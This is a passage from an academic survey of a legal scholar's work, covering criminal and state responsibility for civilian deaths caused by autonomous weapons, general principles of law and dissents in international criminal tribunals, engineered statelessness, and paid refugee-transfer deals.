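An emergently autonomous drone adapts to its surroundings in ways that its commander, and perhaps its developers, cannot follow. This makes intent and knowledge very hard to prove. The Rome Statute requires both unless a rule provides otherwise. In 2014 the ICC's Appeals Chamber held that a defendant must have been virtually certain of the result. Buchan and Tsagourias turn to command responsibility because they think a commander who sends such a weapon into a complex and changing setting cannot be said to intend or know of its crimes.

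According to Justice in Conflict, the legal scholar Marta Bo makes a similar criticism, arguing that a rigid reading of the mental element makes the gap harder to close. Even if the deaths were foreseeable, prosecutors may have no case unless they can find an individual who had the specific intent.

One possible solution is to accept recklessness, or conscious risk-taking. Danaher says this would lower the usual standard for indirect perpetration, and describes two disagreements about what recklessness requires. One is whether the defendant must have thought the risk substantial, or need only have seen a risk that a court later calls substantial. The other is whether the defendant must have foreseen the particular harm, or only harm of that general type.

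Suppose tests show that the drone misidentifies one vehicle in 200. An officer used to artillery may accept that error rate even if a civilian judge does not. After a thousand attacks on single vehicles, the commander can be almost certain that the drone has made at least one mistake, but may never have thought of tractors. A court could well convict if it asks about civilian deaths in general, but probably could not if it asks about this particular convoy.

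The result may also depend on which law the court applies. Coco describes a general who uses an AWS in a city, despite earlier incidents in which it misidentified civilians as combatants, and the system destroys a school. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for the war crime of attacking civilians, as did the Red Cross in its commentary on the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The general could be a perpetrator by that standard but might be acquitted at the ICC, where recklessness is not sufficient by default.

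Earlier incidents matter for the tractors too. Spadaro accepts that the first malfunction may not be a war crime by anyone, but it puts the operator and the commander on notice. The commander may then have to take the drone out of service until it is fixed. If an operator with the necessary mental element later commits a war crime using the faulty drone, the commander can be liable for failing to prevent it. This is ordinary command responsibility, since the subordinate is human.

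Negligence would cover more cases, since it depends on what a reasonable commander would have foreseen, but that is hard to judge for a kind of accident that has never happened. Danaher also worries that, because every military operation carries some risk, a loose standard could make commanders liable for almost any error and deter armies from using or developing the technology. Campaigners for a ban might welcome that, but it would also mean losing whatever benefits the weapons have.

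Crootof (2016) objects on principle in *War torts*. She expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations of the laws of war without any human acting intentionally or recklessly, and thinks nobody should be criminally liable in those cases. Her argument is persuasive for the first strike on the tractors. A conviction would give the villagers' families someone to blame, but the commander did only what other careful officers would have done.

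### A web of responsibility

To address the gap, Jain looks beyond the commander. She suggests that the people on Heyns's list form "a web of overlapping chains of responsibility", both criminal and civil. In the tractor case, investigators would also ask what the programmer knew about farm vehicles, whether anyone hid bad test results, and what the minister knew when authorising the drone.

In *Are Programmers in or out of Control*, Bo describes a tendency to blame the users of autonomous vehicles rather than their programmers or developers. She cites as typical the decision in March 2019 to drop criminal investigations into Uber over an incident with a self-driving car. She also mentions an allegation that the Kargu-2, an autonomous drone, may have been used in fighting in Libya in 2020.

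In a war crimes case against a programmer, Spadaro notes, prosecutors would have to link the programmer's work to both the armed conflict and the crime, and the work may predate the fighting by years. Some scholars have turned to JCE III, the doctrine on foreseeable crimes that Jain had given up by 2014. Coco doubts that the doctrine works if the foreseeable "crime" is entirely the act of a machine.

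The web is more realistic than Sparrow's lone officer, but it can still leave a gap in responsibility because criminal courts judge each defendant separately. If the commander reasonably trusted the tests, the testers reasonably trusted the programmers, and the programmers could not have foreseen the tractors, no one has committed a crime, however many people took part.

Civil liability could fill some of that gap, since it can compensate victims without proof of a guilty mind. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* lists obstacles to this, including immunity for military manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law. Crootof proposes making states pay instead, by holding them responsible for "war torts", or serious violations of the laws of war. She compares autonomous weapons to the Industrial Revolution, which encouraged the growth of modern tort law.

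For the villagers' families, this is probably the most useful remedy, because it does not require them to find a guilty individual. Unlike a criminal conviction, though, it would not single out a person for blame. The two can operate together. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, treats state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as two central ways to keep humans answerable for these weapons.

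Recent proposals also include new crimes. Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, proposes an offence of negligent deployment of autonomous weapons. The offence would avoid the dispute about subordinates, because a commander could be guilty of carelessness with a dangerous weapon. But it would not cover the first strike on the tractors if the testing had been adequate.

The strike then begins to look like an accident with any other well-tested weapon. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department institute, argues on related grounds against the idea of a responsibility gap. Artillery and bombing already put distance between attackers and the people they harm, and on this view AI speeds up that trend without changing the moral structure of war. The comparison is partly fair, but an artillery crew at least chooses its target.

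Spadaro would rather prevent the problem by keeping a human in enough control of the weapon to be directly responsible for what it does. This could mean that a commander trains operators to recognise malfunctions and limits where and for how long the drone may attack. In the UN talks in Geneva, government experts have agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, and by December 2025 they were discussing a draft text.

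## Judges, sources of law and statelessness

Jain seems to have written nothing more about autonomous weapons after her 2016 chapter. That chapter is the only work on weapons or AI in her October 2020 CV, which the European University Institute hosts. The selected publications on her current Northwestern Pritzker School of Law profile include nothing on either subject, though a selected list could omit a short piece. Most of her later articles are about the authority of international criminal judges or how states decide who belongs to them.

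### When the law is silent

In July 1995 Dražen Erdemović, a young soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped shoot hundreds of unarmed Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. He pleaded guilty before the Yugoslavia tribunal, but said that his own side would have killed him if he had refused. The tribunal's statute did not mention duress, the defence that a person acted under such a threat. Jain uses the case in *Judicial Lawmaking and General Principles of Law in International Criminal Law* (2016) to ask where judges should look for an answer when the statute does not provide one.

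When neither treaties nor custom settle a question, international judges can turn to "general principles of law". The statute of the International Court of Justice, the usual authority on sources, describes these only as principles "recognized by civilized nations". Lawyers disagree about what that covers. Jain starts from five meanings identified by the jurist Oscar Schachter:

1. principles found in national legal systems
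2. principles that follow from the nature of the international community, such as the equality of states
3. principles inherent in the idea of law, such as the rule that a specific provision prevails over a general one
4. principles valid in every human society, such as human rights
5. principles of justice based on the rational and social nature of human beings

For each kind of principle, Jain asks where judges can find it (its formal validity) and what gives it authority (its material validity). Judges find the first kind in national laws, and the usual argument for its authority is that states have in effect consented to rules already in their own laws. The last two kinds get their authority from human nature, so national laws are at most evidence of them.

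According to Jain, the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges moved between these meanings without seeming to notice. In Erdemović's appeal, Judges McDonald and Vohrah surveyed the law of 28 countries and found no consistent rule on duress. They then turned to policy, arguing that international law must protect innocent lives and set limits for soldiers. They borrowed much of this reasoning from English and Italian courts. The Appeals Chamber held, by three votes to two, that duress is not a complete defence to killing innocent people.

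Judge Stephen, who dissented, drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey. Most of the countries allowed the defence in some form, and the common law systems were the exception. He traced that exception to the idea that nobody may save their own life by taking an innocent one. This reasoning does not apply if the victims will die whatever the defendant does. Jain notes that Stephen looked harder than the majority for the reasons behind the national rules. But he also appealed to "simple justice", and it is unclear whether he would have allowed the defence on that ground alone.

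In *Furundžija* (1998), the tribunal had to decide whether forced oral penetration was rape or a lesser sexual assault. National laws differed, so the judges relied on the principle of human dignity, although they had said earlier in the judgment that such broad principles were no help. Jain sympathises with the result but finds the method suspect. In *Kupreškić* (2000), the judges cited two American cases in support of one test for overlapping charges and referred to "civil law courts" without explanation.

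### Problems with counting countries

Some of the tribunal's surveys were much wider than others. *Comparative International Law at the ICTY* (Jain, 2015), a shorter version of the same argument, cites a 2014 judgment that drew on 34 jurisdictions, from Algeria to Vietnam. A 2010 decision drew on only ten, nine of them Western.

Jain would not be satisfied if judges simply listed more countries. No court can study every country, so judges pick a few to represent the common law, the civil law and other "legal families". Comparative lawyers devised these groupings mainly for private law and mostly with Europe in mind. Countries in the same family can differ sharply on criminal law. Germany strictly separates perpetrators from accessories, Italy does not, and Austria separates them in form but does not make an accessory's liability depend on the perpetrator's. The "civil law" answer to the main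 question of Jain's 2014 book therefore depends on which country a judge picks.

This is slightly awkward for the book, which relies on English and German law. But the book uses them as a source of ideas for a theory, so they do not have to be typical.

Tribunals can also easily misread the law of a single country. They tend to cite one statute or one case, when the working rule may depend on other judgments, scholarly opinion and the surrounding legal culture. A rule's meaning may also change when judges move it to an international court. The comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand thinks it must, because the meaning depends on the language and culture the rule came from. Alan Watson, another comparative lawyer, thinks legal systems borrow from each other all the time, but even he says they borrow only the idea of a rule. Jain concludes that if a rule changes when it is moved, its existence in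 national codes no longer shows that states agreed to it or that the defendant had fair notice.

The point about notice seems too strong. Someone who knows that every country in his region punishes an act has been warned, even if the tribunal defines the crime a little differently. The judges in *Furundžija* reasoned in roughly this way, since forced oral penetration was a crime whatever it was called.

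### When judges may fill the gap

Judges could resolve every silence in the law in the defendant's favour and leave states to fill the gaps. Jain doubts that this cautious approach would be acceptable in a system so focused on protecting victims. It would also not help with many procedural questions, which judges must settle before a trial can continue.

Jain argues that judges should first interpret the treaties more fully, perhaps by using methods that national courts apply to criminal statutes. If that fails, she would let them use a general principle of law, but not one based on a fragile consensus from a quick survey of national laws. They would have to explain what gives the principle its authority, in terms that the defendant can understand. National law can still help them find a principle, but in her view general principles should remain a secondary source.

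It would be better if judges were open about the choices they already make, but openness may not restrain them much. The *Erdemović* majority gave its policy reasons at length, and Judge Stephen had reasons for the opposite result. Jain uses their disagreement to show that Erdemović could hardly have known whether the defence was available, but her own method would have left him with the same problem. She relies on public scrutiny, and on the courts' need for money and cooperation from states, to keep judges in check.

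The Rome Statute gives judges less room to invent law, because it ranks its sources and puts principles drawn from national laws last. The ICC's judges have also been hard to persuade that such principles exist. In 2006 the prosecutor cited the laws of 22 countries to argue that, as a general principle, a higher court can review a refusal to allow an appeal, but the Appeals Chamber found no such principle.

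Stone Sweet describes a project on general principles by the International Law Commission, the UN body that helps to codify international law. The Commission's 2023 draft conclusions keep the comparative survey but require it to be wide and representative. Jain's doubts about "representative" legal systems apply to that requirement too.

### The value of losing judges

In her next major article on judges, *Radical Dissents in International Criminal Trials* (2017), Jain argues that some dissenting opinions can strengthen a court's legitimacy even as they attack its judgment. A dissent is "radical" in her sense because of its content and rhetorical style. It gives defendants, lawyers and later judges a legal language for challenging the majority's account of events inside the courtroom, and victims, scholars and campaigners can use the same language outside. The trial becomes a place where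 people can contest the official version, which may make them more willing to accept the institution.

Judge Stephen's dissent in *Erdemović* was probably not radical, since he worked from the same survey as the majority. His argument lost, but the Rome Statute, which states adopted the following year, recognises duress and makes no express exception for killing. It is hard to say how much his dissent influenced that.

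A more obvious candidate is the opinion of Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge at the Tokyo trial of Japan's wartime leaders, who would have acquitted every defendant. Xavier, a legal scholar at the University of Windsor in Canada, examines how the opinion came to be overlooked as a relevant dissent in international criminal law, and wants to recover what Pal wrote about evidence and procedure. Japanese nationalists have also used the opinion to defend Japan's conduct in the war, even though Pal accepted that Japanese troops had committed atrocities.

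Combs (2022), in *Dissent and Legitimacy*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Jain's. She argues that praise for dissents ignores what is peculiar about mass atrocity trials, and that quantitative and qualitative evidence suggests separate opinions are likely to delegitimise an already fragile system. This risk matters more because dissents are more common in these courts than anywhere else, as she observes in *The Impact of Separate Opinions on International Criminal Law*. The two positions are partly compatible, because Combs assesses separate opinions in general, while Jain makes a claim about what a small group of them could do. Jain's claim is harder to test, because the benefits she has in mind may take decades to appear.

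### Trying only the leaders

The choice of defendants also shapes the historical record. In 2016 Jain won a McKnight Land-Grant Professorship at Minnesota for a project on this subject. According to the University of Minnesota's *Leadership Crimes* page, international courts usually try senior leaders, who were far from the killing and whom the victims never met, and leave everyone else to national courts. Jain asks whether this distorts history, betrays victims' expectations and defeats the purpose of the trials.

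These questions raise a difficulty for her earlier work. In her 2014 book, she holds both the leader and the soldiers responsible. If only the leader stands trial, the public hears half of that account. But no international court could try more than a tiny fraction of the people who take part in a mass crime.

Jain's 2020 CV lists no publication called "Leadership Crimes". Her paper *Atrocity's Glass Booth* argues that mass atrocity trials portray defendants too simply. Some are presented as enemies of all humanity, and the rest as permanent perpetrators, as if their whole lives led up to the crime or followed from it and they had always chosen freely. Erdemović, who said he had to kill or die, fits that picture badly. Jain links these portrayals to the need to justify international criminal law.

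### How states make people stateless

Jain has been interested in membership of a state since at least her 2016 fellowship in South Africa. The Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study lists her work there on the legitimacy of international criminal law alongside a project that starts from Hannah Arendt's phrase "the right to have rights". Arendt, a political theorist, coined the phrase after seeing the mass displacement and statelessness that followed the Second World War. A stateless person is one whom no state regards as its national.

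Jain's *Manufacturing Statelessness* (2022) argues that states can produce statelessness on purpose, although people often think of it as an accident of war, changing borders or badly drafted laws. An openly racist citizenship law would attract attention, so in Jain's account states manipulate three criteria that look neutral: time, territory and administrative practice. The article puts the reported number of stateless people at 3.9 million. It won that year's Francis Deák Prize, the highest academic award of the *American Journal of International Law*.

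Her main example is the "zero option" rule, which gives citizenship to everyone who was physically present in the country on a certain date. Although the rule mentions no ethnic group, if members of a marginalised group are less likely to have papers from that date, they may lose their citizenship or spend years dependent on officials' decisions.

The three criteria can combine, as they did in the Indian state of Assam. Jain cites a study of how states turn minorities into foreigners, which covers India and the Dominican Republic. To get onto Assam's register of citizens, people had to show that they or their ancestors had lived in India before 25 March 1971, around the start of the war that created Bangladesh. A woman who was born at home, never went to school and moved to another village when she married may have no proof of who her father was, even if her family has been in Assam for generations.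 About 33 million people applied, and the list published in 2019 left out some 1.9 million.

People excluded from the register could appeal to special tribunals, so exclusion did not make them stateless at once. Critics had seen the register mainly as a threat to Bengali-speaking Muslims, but many of those excluded were Hindus, which makes it harder to show that the state targeted one group.

Jain's preferred legal tool, the indirect discrimination claim, avoids part of this difficulty because claimants do not usually have to prove a hostile motive. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. She wants advocates to bring such claims before many courts and human rights bodies, including ones that cannot issue binding rulings. Even a successful claim would not prove her thesis, because it would show that the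 rule had an unfair effect but not whether the government intended it. States will also reply that any citizenship law needs a cut-off date and some form of proof.

She criticizes the UN refugee agency's 2014 campaign to end statelessness within ten years, a goal it did not meet. The campaign addressed accidental gaps and open discrimination, but she thinks it overlooked hidden discrimination. She sees the same preference for technical solutions in the League of Nations, which in the 1920s treated statelessness as a problem of mismatched nationality laws. Identity documents help people prove who they are, but a new registration system run by a hostile government can also entrench their exclusion.

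### Refugees for money

*Refugee Markets* (Jain 2025) is about people who have fled their own state and need another to take them in. The journal dates the article to fall 2025, but the issue may have come out later. Northwestern Pritzker School of Law describes the article as "published this year" in a profile that also mentions Jain's current editorship, which began in April 2026.

The article describes what she calls "marketization", in which a government in the Global North pays one in the Global South, in cash, aid, military equipment or other goods, to receive refugees. Some scholars defend market models as the next-best option when voters in rich countries are hostile to immigration, because a poor country gets money it needs and refugees get a place to live that they might not otherwise have. *Competing for Refugees* (Blocher and Gulati 2016), for example, offers a market-based answer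 to the refugee crisis.

Jain objects that these deals make an already unequal division of responsibility worse by moving even more refugees to poorer countries, and that they turn refugees into "widgets to be warehoused and distributed around the world".

Gerver (2018) attributes a version of the second objection to the political philosopher Michael Sandel and others, who argue that paying another state to take refugees treats them like toxic waste. Payment does not always carry that meaning. Governments pay foster carers, and nobody thinks this insults the children. The meaning seems to depend on whether the money helps someone care for the refugees or helps the paying state get rid of them. Jain's point about inequality is harder to answer, because it applies even when everyone involved treats the refugees well.

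She wants lawyers and judges to resist these schemes with tools that domestic and international law already provide. Britain's 2022 agreement to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, which came with large payments, suggests that those tools have limits. The UK Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful in 2023 because Rwanda might have sent refugees back to countries where they were in danger, not because of the payments. A similar deal with a country that had a reliable asylum system might have survived, even though both of Jain's objections could still apply to it.
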